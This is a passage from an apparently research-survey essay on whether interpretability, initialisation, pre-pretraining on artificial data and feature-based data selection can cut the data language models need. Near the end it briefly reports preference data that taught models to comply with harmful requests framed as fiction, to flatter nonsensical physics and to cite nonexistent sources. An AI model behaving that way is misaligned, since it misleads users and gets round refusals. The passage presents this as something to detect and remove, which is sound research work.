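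Learning this task by gradient descent is much harder than the number of examples suggests. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that many kinds of neural network can learn it, but that the number of training steps grows roughly like the number of bits raised to a power that increases with the number of secret positions. If there are three secret positions, a learner that has found two of them still predicts no better than chance, so it gets almost no sign that it is getting closer. The paper showed that networks nevertheless make steady progress towards the solution, though this progress does not show in the loss.

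If every step uses new examples, as in most language-model pretraining, the number of examples grows with the number of steps. Telling the network which positions matter would then save a huge amount of data compared with gradient descent, but only about 20 examples compared with an exhaustive search. The multiplier therefore depends as much on the learner as on the task. Singhal, Malach and colleagues described the same gap for short programs in general. If language models use much of their data to make up for a weak search, better search methods could achieve the same saving even without interpretability.

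### What does not carry over to language

A single short rule generates the whole table for modular addition, but nobody knows of a short algorithm that does the same for language. Modelling text requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many facts. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many families of circuits that form at different speeds, with no sharp division between memorising and generalising. If they are right, researchers could not save data by supplying one algorithm or removing one delay before the model generalises.

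Howe looked for such a delay in two artificial grammars in which verbs had to agree with their subjects. The networks typically reached 90% accuracy within 500 passes, then got worse as training continued. The extra training term raised the peak to 95% but did not stop the decline. Most methods that speed up grokking shorten a stage that did not occur here.

Language models do even simple arithmetic in a less tidy way. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that models trained on addition from scratch are less accurate than pretrained ones, and that giving them only the pretrained embeddings for numbers closes the gap. Since those embeddings contain wave patterns, developers could calculate similar embeddings directly instead of having models learn them from text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that researchers have improved how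 models learn arithmetic by hard-coding such patterns. But *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that language models represent numbers with more than waves, and seem to handle three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones.

Supplying a language model with one short rule in advance may save very little data. Models learn one such rule, the induction head, within about the first 5 billion tokens. Even if supplying it made all of those tokens unnecessary, the saving on a run of 15 trillion tokens would be 0.03%. The actual saving would be smaller, because the model learns many other things from the same text. A tenfold saving would require either a very large number of such rules or a few that underlie most of what a model learns.

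The regression example suggests a less demanding route, in which researchers supply a good list of features and the model learns the rest. But the example assumes the list is complete. If the list omits one of the 10 relevant features, and the others cannot make up for it, some error will remain however many examples the model sees. For language, nobody has a list known to be complete, and different sparse autoencoders produce different lists.

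## Building learned structure into a network before training

Some patterns recur in many trained networks, and researchers can try to build them into a new network even without a complete list of the features behind language. They can do this through the network's initial weights, its architecture, or a short period of training on artificial data. If a model uses much of its training text to learn such patterns, a network that starts with them should need less text.

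### Starting from weights that look trained

Training normally starts from random weights. A network that starts from a trained model's weights learns a new task much faster, partly because those weights store what the old model learned. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) asked whether some of the advantage comes from simple patterns in the weights that a person could write down without training anything. They called starting a network with such patterns mimetic initialisation.

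They looked at vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches like tokens. Each attention head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine how strongly one patch attends to another, while the value matrix W_V and the projection matrix W_proj determine what information passes between them. If x_i and x_j are the lists of numbers for two patches, and k is the size of the head, the attention that patch i pays to patch j depends on this score:

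score = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √k

In an untrained network, the product W_Q W_Kᵀ is random noise. In trained ones it often had large positive numbers along its diagonal, which makes it resemble the identity matrix I. The product of the value and projection matrices tended to have a negative diagonal. Trockman and Kolter therefore started new networks with

W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ α₁Z₁ + β₁I

W_V W_proj ≈ α₂Z₂ − β₂I

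where Z₁ and Z₂ are random matrices and the four numbers α and β set the balance between noise and pattern. When the first product is close to the identity, the score is roughly the similarity between two patches. Each patch then attends mostly to itself and its neighbours, because x also contains the patch's position. The minus sign in the second formula makes the head subtract some of what it attends to. Trockman and Kolter suggest that this may help the network detect edges.

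On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the formulas raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 86.1% to 90.8%, and some larger models gained more than five points. On the much bigger ImageNet, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.9% with a simple training recipe. With a stronger recipe and twice as many passes over the images, the gain was only about half a point.

Trockman and Kolter also tried copying the attention weights and position information from a model trained on ImageNet. This gave 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.4% for the formulas. The formulas had some advantage because their four numbers had been tuned on CIFAR-10, but they still worked as well as copying while being a very short description.

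These are gains in accuracy, and it is unclear how much data they would save. Trockman and Kolter expected the formulas to help most when images were scarce, so they trained networks on smaller and smaller parts of CIFAR-10. The gain did not increase as the data shrank.

Language models benefit much less. In GPT-2, the patterns are fainter and the signs are often reversed. Imitating GPT-2's positive value-projection diagonal brought no improvement, so Trockman and Kolter used the vision formulas on text too. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell from 28.87 to 28.21 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This is a reduction of about 0.02 in the loss.

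A larger test was more discouraging. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried several settings of the formulas on a language model with 400 million parameters. The best setting lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 17.81, reducing the loss by about 0.001. Briefly training the same model on artificial data beforehand lowered perplexity to 16.32, reducing the loss by 0.088.

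Imitating patterns found in trained weights does not always help, even in image networks. In *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, Trockman and Kolter (2026) studied feed-forward blocks by training about 10,000 tiny image networks from different random starts and examining how the weights varied together across them. Based on one pattern, they added a small constant to all the starting weights in a block's first layer. This helped in runs of 10 to 20 passes through the training data, but in one type of network most of the benefit had gone by 50 passes. They also found that the weights of a block's two layers tended to have opposite signs in vision transformers. Starting new networks that way brought no benefit, so this pattern may be only a by-product of training.

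Starting weights derived from mathematical analysis may work better than weights that imitate trained networks. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) derives them from a theory of what makes attention layers easy to train. The query and key matrices do not stretch their input more in some directions than in others, and the value matrix is the identity. A standard-size vision transformer initialised this way reached 81.5% on ImageNet, against 80.5% with mimetic initialisation and 80.3% with ordinary random weights. Several such models matched the ordinary final accuracy 20–30% sooner, but they did so with fewer passes over the same images, so the method saved training time but not data. On a small collection of pet photographs, conditioned and mimetic initialisation both raised accuracy from 26.7% to 47.7%.

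One difficulty is that training can erase what researchers put into the initial weights. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a very small problem. Two inputs, x₀ and x₁, are each either 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. The training data includes every combination except two −1s. The formula x₀ + x₁ − 1 gives the right answer for those three combinations, but gives −3 instead of 1 for the fourth. Transformers tend to learn this simpler, wrong formula.

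Ma and colleagues gave the network an attention pattern that suits the true rule, and compared two places to put it. In some runs they chose initial query and key weights that produced the pattern. In others they added a mask M, a separate table of adjustable numbers, to the attention scores:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log σ(M))

Q and K are the queries and keys, d is their size, softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and σ maps each entry of M to a value between 0 and 1. A strongly negative entry almost blocks one position from attending to another. Both versions began with nearly the same attention pattern. The networks with the pattern in their weights lost it during training and always got the unseen case wrong. The networks with the mask kept the pattern and always got that case right.

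The researchers then trained networks to add and multiply three-digit numbers, using a small part of the million possible pairs. The table shows the share of new problems the networks got entirely right. Ma and colleagues tried two ways of putting the pattern into the weights, and the table includes only the better result.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary start | Pattern in initial weights | Pattern in mask |
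|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4,000 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 60.4% |
| Multiplication | 30,000 | 6.5% | 10.0% | 77.5% |

As training changes the query and key weights to represent the input better, it also changes the attention pattern. The mask has its own parameters, and the formula makes those for strongly encouraged connections change very little. However, people designed the masks knowing which digits affect which. Ma and colleagues call this "an oracle assumption", and say it is less clear what the right pattern would be for language.

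### Training on artificial data first

Researchers can have a network learn a pattern from artificial data instead of writing it into the weights. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of brackets for this step, called pre-pretraining. In one language, the brackets nest, as in ([{}]). In another, every open bracket must still close, but the pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. A model has to keep track of all the open brackets to know which ones can close next.

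Hu and colleagues first compared several languages by training models with 160 million parameters on one of them, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Crossing brackets helped most. About 30 million tokens of them were enough, and larger amounts helped less. Starting with random strings made the models worse at text, so not just any early training helps. Strings that imitated the short-range statistics of the brackets without obeying the rule helped less than the real ones, so the rule itself also mattered.

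They then trained models with a billion parameters. The ordinary model used 1.63 billion tokens of web text. The model trained on brackets before text reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, which is 33% less data, or a data efficiency multiplier of 1.48. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the network still used what it had learned from brackets. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the network on text, and then switched off the other half. The network did worse than with all its heads, but much better than when they kept a random half or only the half that mattered less for brackets. So the heads that mattered most for brackets continued to matter for language, whereas the attention patterns that Ma and colleagues wrote into the weights faded.

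Still, a billion-parameter model would normally train on about 20 billion tokens. If the brackets gave it only a fixed head start of half a billion tokens, the multiplier would fall from 1.48 to about 1.03 in a run of that length.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage can grow instead. They generated their artificial data with neural cellular automata. Each automaton is a 12-by-12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states, and a small network with random weights computes a cell's next state from that cell and its neighbours. Every sequence uses a different random network, so the language model has to infer a new rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

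After training on 164 million tokens of this artificial data, a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched ordinary training on 32 billion tokens of educational web text 1.3 times sooner. A model with 3 billion parameters matched ordinary training on 98 billion tokens 1.6 times sooner, and its advantage grew during the run. These figures are data multipliers because the researchers counted the artificial tokens and did not repeat any text. The larger run saved about 37 billion tokens, more than 200 for each artificial token. A fixed head start of the size Hu and colleagues measured could not explain a saving that large.

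On another collection, OpenWebText, the improvement in perplexity instead fell with size, from 8.6% for a model with 400 million parameters to 5.8% for one with 3 billion. Leading models also train on more than a hundred times as much text as Lee and colleagues' largest model, so it is uncertain whether the gain would last at that scale.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used even less artificial data, generated by simple programs that sort a list, remove duplicates or merge two lists without repeats. After training on about 2 million tokens of this data, a model with 124 million parameters needed 55% as much web text to reach the same loss as ordinary training. The saving was smaller for code and smaller still for mathematics problems. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also improved consistently.

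However, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, found no saving from artificial data when they compared it with a carefully tuned baseline. Their data described a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. Given a series of additions and removals, the model had to output what was left. They trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters using the Muon optimizer, which considerably improved the baseline models. Training on the stack task first left the smaller model's loss on text about the same and made the larger model's slightly worse.

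| Study | Artificial data | Parameters | Ordinary training data | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Crossing brackets | 1 billion | 1.63 billion tokens, web text | 1.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | 124 million | 655 million, web text | 1.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | 124 million | 1 billion, code | 1.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | about 124 million | 1.6 billion, mathematics | 1.2 |
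| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 1.6 billion | 32 billion, web text | 1.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 3 billion | 98 billion, web text | 1.6 |
| Shinnick and colleagues | Stack | 135 and 360 million | 2.7 and 7.2 billion, web text | about 1 |

Shinnick and colleagues changed both the artificial task and the optimizer, so their result does not show which change removed the saving. Testing Lee and colleagues' automata with Muon at several sizes would help settle this. If a better optimizer provides some of the same benefit as artificial data, developers who already use one would gain less from that data.

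Part of the benefit may also not show up in the loss. Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned their models on questions that require several steps, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. The stack task raised the smaller model's score on one such test by 3.9 points out of 100. The models improved mostly on questions where each step depends on the one before, and did not consistently improve at comparing separate facts. Replacing the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, eliminated the gain.

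The stack task helped most when the researchers used it before training on text, less when they inserted it partway through, and not at all when they used it afterward. When it came first, the benefit lasted through billions of tokens of text.

All these methods have the advantage that a short program can generate the artificial data. Unlike a helper model, the program needs no text of its own, so the multiplier is nearly the same when all the text used in the pipeline is counted. But even the best multiplier in the table is far below ten.

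### What looking inside contributed

Researchers used interpretability more to explain these methods than to devise them. Hu and colleagues chose their bracket languages using linguistics and mathematical theory about which rules transformers can express. They examined the attention heads after the method had worked. Shinnick and colleagues chose the stack task because it had worked well in earlier experiments, and they left studying the circuits it creates to future work.

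Lee and colleagues came closer to using a known circuit. They suspected that working out an automaton's rule would encourage induction heads, and tested their models on repeated random sequences. The models had 22 times as many heads with the attention pattern of induction heads as untrained networks. The automata can therefore create such heads before the model sees any text, but this doesn't establish that the heads caused the later saving, because ordinary models also form them early in training on text.

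In Hu and colleagues' experiments, knowing one useful circuit was not enough to pick useful data. They pre-pretrained models on strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123, which a researcher might well choose to produce induction heads. This copying language did not help at any length of pre-pretraining.

Jiang and colleagues provide the best example of examining a network's internals to save more data. To find which parts of the network held the useful structure, they kept some layers after the artificial stage and reset the others to random weights. For web text, keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best. The model then needed 42% of the ordinary text instead of 55%, which raises the multiplier from 1.8 to 2.4. The researchers had to locate the useful structure but didn't have to understand how it worked.

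Even this finding may not hold for other artificial data. When Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with their automata, the attention layers mattered most, and keeping the feed-forward layers made the model worse at web text. A developer would probably have to repeat the test for each new kind of artificial data.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a formula might one day replace the artificial stage, because the programs that generate the data are so short. Simple attempts have failed. Lee and colleagues gave a new network random weights with the same basic statistics as a network trained on automata, and perplexity fell only from 17.83 to 17.77. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer of small models, which kept the weights' sizes but destroyed their arrangement, most of the benefit disappeared.

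Even a perfect formula would not save much more data, because it would replace only artificial tokens, which are very easy to generate. Understanding what a network learns in the artificial stage would be more valuable if it helped researchers design data the network could learn more from. Lee and colleagues found one rough guide without looking inside the network. Models trained on code, which compresses more easily than web text, gained most from simpler, more compressible automata.

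### Changing the architecture

Ma and colleagues' mask worked because it was a separate part of the network that training left mostly unchanged. Several changes to language-model architectures also build in something researchers had learned about circuits.

The most direct is the "smeared key", the alteration that let Olsson and colleagues produce induction heads in a one-layer model. It does the earlier head's job by mixing each position's key with the previous one:

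new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the key at position j, and the network learns α for each head. Olsson and colleagues built this to test cause and effect, and did not measure how much text it would save. Induction heads form so early in training that the saving could only be tiny.

In 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used similar findings to improve state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token and so are faster on long passages. Existing versions did badly on small tasks that require an induction head or the recall of an earlier pair. The researchers' new design, H3, added one component that remembers recent tokens and another that compares tokens by multiplication. A 125-million-parameter version that kept two ordinary attention layers beat a transformer by 1.0 point of perplexity on OpenWebText. That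 suggests some saving in data, but the researchers' main aim was speed.

Its successor Hyena, which Michael Poli and colleagues published in 2023, also drew on recall tasks. Hyena used about 20% less computation than transformers of similar size but needed the same amount of text to match them, so its data multiplier was close to 1. MesaNet, the version of the mesa-layer for real text, also had a multiplier close to 1.

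Canon layers, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu introduced in 2025, use an idea much like the smeared key. They add to each token's representation a weighted sum of the representations of the tokens just before it. On artificial tasks, they roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps a model could manage. This is a substantial gain in ability, but it does not translate directly into needing less ordinary text for training.

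Mixing neighbouring tokens in this way is a small convolution, so it is about as general as the built-in structure that has survived the bitter lesson in vision. It has also spread furthest. Mamba, a widely used successor to H3, and most layers of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Next include a short convolution. Developers chose these designs mainly to handle long texts with less computation and memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use anything similar.

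## Choosing training data by its effect inside the model

Training on bracket strings and cellular automata helps because of the structures it builds inside a network, but researchers found these kinds of data mostly through theory and trial and error. A more direct approach is to measure how each kind of data affects a network's internals, then choose the data that produces the desired structure. If a network learns most of what is useful from a small share of its training data, a developer who could identify that share might be able to leave out the rest.

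### Working backwards from a circuit to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe a way to calculate such a choice. In patterning, researchers start with the structure they want in a network and work out what data would produce it. The method has four steps:

1. Choose some internal measurements. For an attention head, Wang and Murfet hold the rest of the network fixed, make many small random changes to the head's weights, and record how much the loss rises on average. Call this average μ.
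2. Find how much μ would change if the training data contained slightly more of one kind of text. This response, per unit of change in the data, is the susceptibility. Physicists use the same word for how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.
3. Collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each measurement and a column for each kind of data. A small change in the data, dh, then produces the internal change dμ = χ dh.
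4. Pick the internal change dμ and solve for the data: dh = χ⁺ dμ. Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that also works when the numbers of rows and columns differ. If several data changes would do the job, it gives the smallest.

Nobody has to retrain the network to fill in χ, because the random weight changes from the first step are enough. For a single token, the susceptibility is

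χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in loss from changing the head, ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. Suppose the weight changes that raise φ tend to make the model better at this token than at text in general. More copies of the token would then favour such weights, and μ would rise.

A made-up example with two measurements and two kinds of text illustrates the last step. The table shows the effect of adding one percentage point of each kind to the training mix.

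| | Repeated phrases | Computer code |
|---|---|---|
| Induction measurement | +4 | +1 |
| Bracket measurement | +2 | +3 |

Suppose a developer wants to raise the induction measurement by 1 without changing the bracket measurement. The inverse of this matrix has rows (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.4). Multiplying it by the desired change (1, 0) gives dh = (0.3, −0.2), so the developer should add 0.3 points of repeated phrases and remove 0.2 points of code. The induction measurement then changes by 4 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 1, and the bracket measurement by 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 0. Adding 0.25 points of repeated phrases alone would also raise the induction measurement by 1, but it would raise the bracket measurement by 0.5.

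The method works less well when two kinds of data have nearly the same effects. If the bottom row were (4, 1.1), the same request would require 2.75 more points of repeated phrases and 10 fewer points of code. The equation holds only for small changes, so its prediction for changes this large may be wrong.

### Strengthening and suppressing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried this on a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. They measured how all 16 heads respond to each token in a large sample of the training text, then looked for the main patterns in the results. The second-largest pattern accounted for only about 2% of the variation, but it identified the tokens that continue a repeated phrase and the heads that make up the induction circuit.

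They then trained new models in which those tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much towards the loss, with four models at each weight. At a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. At weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and copied more strongly. Ordinary models typically had one induction head, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

The circuit formed sooner, but the models did not get better at predicting text. When Wang and Murfet compared one model from each group on the original text, the ordinary one had the lowest loss. The extra emphasis on repetition evidently hurt prediction elsewhere more than it helped, so a reweighted model would need more text than an ordinary one to reach the same loss. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that strings of pure repetition, which ought to encourage induction heads, were poor preparation for language.

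The measurements also came from a model that had already finished training on the same kind of text. They required about 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the model on one sample), roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, and suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities with less compute. But a simple text search could find most repeated phrases, and Wang and Murfet did not test whether reweighting those tokens would have worked as well.

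A finished model may also be a poor guide to one that is still learning. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that susceptibilities are measured by sampling weights close to the current ones, not by continuing training and observing the result. Wang and Murfet hope eventually to adjust the data during training, which would require new measurements as training proceeds. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes such measurements at several points as a transformer trains on a physics problem.

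Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) influenced circuits in larger models by a different method. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, they estimated which training samples contributed most to particular attention heads in Pythia, a family of open language models. Removing or adding a few of these samples changed when the heads emerged, while removing or adding random samples had no effect. Highly repetitive text, such as documents marked up in LaTeX or XML, was especially influential. The models' in-context learning changed along with their induction heads, which strengthens the causal case that Olsson and colleagues could make only for small models. The study does not establish how much text a developer could leave out.

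### Choosing between two rules

Patterning may be more useful when more than one rule fits the training data. In Wang and Murfet's second experiment, small transformers had to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested. The training set left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. The missing strings served as the test. A network that checks the nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores near 0.

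Wang and Murfet relied on a theory that learning favours the less complex of two solutions that fit the data equally well. Complexity here means how precisely the weights must be set for the solution to work. To promote one rule, they would look for training strings that make the other rule more complex. Both rules give the same answer on every such string, so the labels do not indicate which rule is intended.

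Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities to 1,024 strings in 30 models that other researchers had trained, and compared the three that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two more of one kind of bracket than the other, and closing brackets tend to outnumber opening ones partway through. For each kind, they generated about 19,000 new strings and put several copies of each into the training set in place of ordinary incorrect strings. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the training set.

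With the original data, the mean score on the unseen cases was 0.310. Adding almost-nested strings lowered it to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. The change worked as planned because the new strings made the nesting rule more complex and left the counting rule about as complex as before.

Adding almost-equal strings raised the mean to 0.497, as Wang and Murfet wanted, but not in the way they expected. Both rules became less complex, and the nesting rule's complexity fell much further, whereas they had meant to make counting more complex. They suggest that the change to the data was too large for an equation that assumes tiny changes. The method picked useful strings, but the prediction of how they would help was wrong, so a developer could not count on the next intervention to push the model in the intended direction.

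The result is still striking because none of the added strings distinguishes the two rules. A developer who knew about the ambiguity could resolve it much more easily by adding strings like "))((" with the correct label. Patterning would have an advantage when nobody can obtain examples that distinguish the rules, or nobody has thought of them.

Neither experiment measured a saving in total data. The reweighted language models were trained on the same text as the ordinary ones, and the altered bracket sets contained roughly as many strings as the original set of 200,000.

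### Selecting fine-tuning examples by their features

Several groups have used a model's internals to select data for fine-tuning, where they could measure the reduction in data directly. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that help a model do a task. They listed the features active on most examples of the task, amplified each in turn, and kept the one that most improved the model's answers. They then scored every candidate training example by how strongly it activated that feature, and fine-tuned on the top half.

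They tried this on mathematics, summarisation and translation with three models. The table gives the percentage of mathematics test problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts. The "best rival" is the highest score among three methods that do not examine features. One keeps the examples with the lowest loss, another selects for instructive difficulty, and the third selects for variety.

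| Model | No fine-tuning | All 93,700 examples | Random half | Best rival's half | Half chosen by feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 11.2 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 26.6 | 45.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 55.7 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 |

Training on the half chosen by features beat training on the full set in all three cases, which implies a multiplier of at least 2 for the fine-tuning data. For Gemma, even the best 20% of the examples beat the full set, so the multiplier is above 5. Qwen3's advantage was only 0.3 points, which is one or two problems on a 500-problem test. In summarisation, the chosen half beat the full set by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In translation, Gemma scored 68.1 with the chosen half, 65.9 with the full set and 62.9 with a random half.

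Shi and colleagues attribute Gemma's larger gains to its better autoencoders. They had the resources to train autoencoders for only some of Qwen3's layers. Qwen3 also had much less room to improve. The method was sensitive to how many features it used. When they scored examples with the best five features instead of the best one, Gemma's mathematics score dropped from 37.8 to 31.8, slightly below its score when trained on the full set.

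It is also unclear what the winning mathematics feature represents. Amplifying it made the model use words such as "answer" and "final" more often, so the feature may have picked out examples that end in a clearly stated answer. An untuned model needs to learn to end its responses this way before a marking program can give it credit. A developer could select such examples without an autoencoder.

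Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, reduced the data much further, to 100 examples. They passed each dataset through Gemma 3 and one of its autoencoders, ranked the features by how strongly and steadily they were active, and kept the examples that best expressed the top five. They used these examples to fine-tune two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 on conversations and Qwen3 on instructions. The "chat" columns below show how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to a reference model's, and the "tests" columns show average scores on standard benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

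| Training examples | Llama, chat | Llama, tests | Qwen3, chat | Qwen3, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |
| 100 at random | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 chosen by GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 chosen by S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 chosen by features | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |

GRAPE favours examples to which the model already assigns high probability, and S2L selects examples using how a smaller model's loss on each one changes during training. Neither uses interpretability, and the feature method did not consistently beat them. On chat, it ranked first of the three with Llama and last with Qwen3. The judge used only 300 prompts, so Llama's 0.95% amounts to about three wins. On the benchmarks, Llama did slightly better with random examples than with any of the three methods.

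The same four features ranked highest for both datasets. Three are described as "possessive 's", "numbers after quotes" and "quotation marks followed by numbers", and the fourth has no available description. Swift and Psounis could check only one of these descriptions against examples, and it did not fit well. If these features are useful for choosing data, nobody yet understands why, so the method is more like an unusual statistical filter than a way of using knowledge about the model.

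### Filtering and writing questions with circuits

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, worked with circuits instead of single features. They used three existing scores for how useful a training example is: whether a model learns it reliably, how large the model's early error on it is, and whether learning it moves the weights in a direction that also helps on other questions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, they identified the connections most active on high-scoring examples and those most active on low-scoring ones. Each resulting circuit had 250 connections, about 0.3% of the network's total.

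They then fine-tuned on the 30% of a set of science questions that most strongly activated a circuit. Across nine variants of the method, accuracy ranged from 84.8% to 87.7%. Random selections of the same size gave 84.0% to 85.8%, and the full set gave 87.4% to 87.6%. Selecting by the original usefulness scores, without circuits, did worse than random selection, at 66.2% to 85.1%.

So the circuits contained some useful information, and the best variant matched the full set with less than a third of the questions. But it was the best of nine, and it beat the full set by about three questions in a thousand. Puzzlingly, questions that activated the circuits for low-scoring examples were about as good for training as those that activated the circuits for high-scoring ones. If the circuits tracked usefulness as Lee, Hong and Lee intended, the questions that activated the high-scoring circuits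 should have been clearly better.

The researchers also used the circuits to write new questions. They adjusted the model's activations and attention while it generated text, to make the questions easier to learn, more challenging or more relevant. They then trained a smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on mixtures of original and new questions, 50% to 70% of them original.

| Training questions | Same kind of science questions | A different science test |
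|---|---|---|
| Original only | 83.4% | 76.2% |
| Original and prompted | 82.8–83.7% | 72.1–72.9% |
| Original and circuit-steered | 83.9–85.8% | 73.5–74.9% |

Steering produced better questions than describing the desired questions in a prompt. On the unfamiliar test, though, the original questions alone gave the best result. Steering raised accuracy on the familiar test by about 2 points over unsteered generation when a filter removed weak questions, but by only 0.3 points without the filter.

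### Why a smaller fine-tuning set is a weaker result

In Swift and Psounis's experiment, Qwen3 scored 12.00% on chat after training on 100 random instructions and 12.16% after training on the full set of about 52,000. The random set was about 500 times smaller, though its benchmark average was 1.8 points lower. The model had learned nearly everything it needed in pretraining, and the instructions mainly taught it how to present an answer. Nearly matching the full set with a very small one is therefore weak evidence that the examples were chosen well, and comparing them with random examples is a much better test.

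The saving is also negligible compared with pretraining data. Swift and Psounis limited each example to 256 tokens, so the full instruction set contains at most 13 million tokens, whereas Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion.

Selection does not reduce the data that someone has to collect if the method needs the full set to choose from. Shi and colleagues started with 93,700 mathematics problems with solutions. However, their method can measure the feature at the end of the question, before the model processes the answer. A company could therefore score the questions first and pay experts to answer only the best ones, which would save human work.

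Pretraining on less text is harder. An untrained network has no features or circuits to examine, so developers have to use an earlier model to choose the text. Pretraining also has to supply facts, which are less likely to be redundant than worked solutions that teach the same method. If developers are running out of text, discarding half of what they have helps only if that half was making the model worse.

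None of this rules out a large reduction in pretraining data. A developer could test for one by using an old model's features to choose text for a new model, then comparing the result with random selection and with ordinary quality filters. But the fine-tuning results are only weak evidence of how that comparison would turn out.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Goodfire has used a model's internals to find out what a dataset would teach it, so that developers can decide which of those lessons it should learn. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examines preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. A common training method makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, so the model may learn anything the preferred answers happen to share, such as bold type or flattery.

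Before training Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs, the researchers ran them through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features of preferred and rejected answers. They used the differences to predict which groups of features training would strengthen. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes across the whole dataset, and 58% for behaviours that appear only with certain kinds of prompt.

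Goodfire's June 2026 account of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes some surprises among the roughly 260,000 pairs. Many trained the model to comply with harmful requests if the user presented them as fiction. Others trained it to praise nonsensical theories of physics or to link to sources that did not exist.

Once developers know about an unwanted lesson, they can remove the examples that teach it, or keep the examples and change the reward:

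r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward for an answer, s measures how strongly the answer expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. If preferred answers use more bold type, the correction cancels the part of the reward due to bold type, and the model can still learn from the rest of the answer. This method puts into practice what McGrath proposed with the pirate example. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced others too, though corrections based on sparse-autoencoder features had fewer side effects than those based on simple probes.

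Bhalla and colleagues mainly compared their interventions with one another. An earlier Goodfire study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared a probe with random choice and with methods that don't use the model's activations. It examined OLMo 2 7B, an open model that became more willing to answer harmful requests after training on 378,000 preference pairs. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked as most responsible reduced this behaviour by 63% without lowering scores in mathematics or instruction following. Removing the same number of pairs chosen at random, by another language model or by a gradient-based method had less effect. The probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for the language model and $320 for the gradient-based method. However, the language model and the gradient-based method did better than the probe when only a small number of pairs were removed.

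In this case, looking inside the model was the best way to choose data. But the aim was to prevent a behaviour rather than to use less data, and the developers still used 92% of the pairs. If the result were otherwise as good as training on all the pairs, the multiplier would be 1.09. Finding a problem before training avoids a failed run, which can be worth far more to a company than saving 8% of the data.

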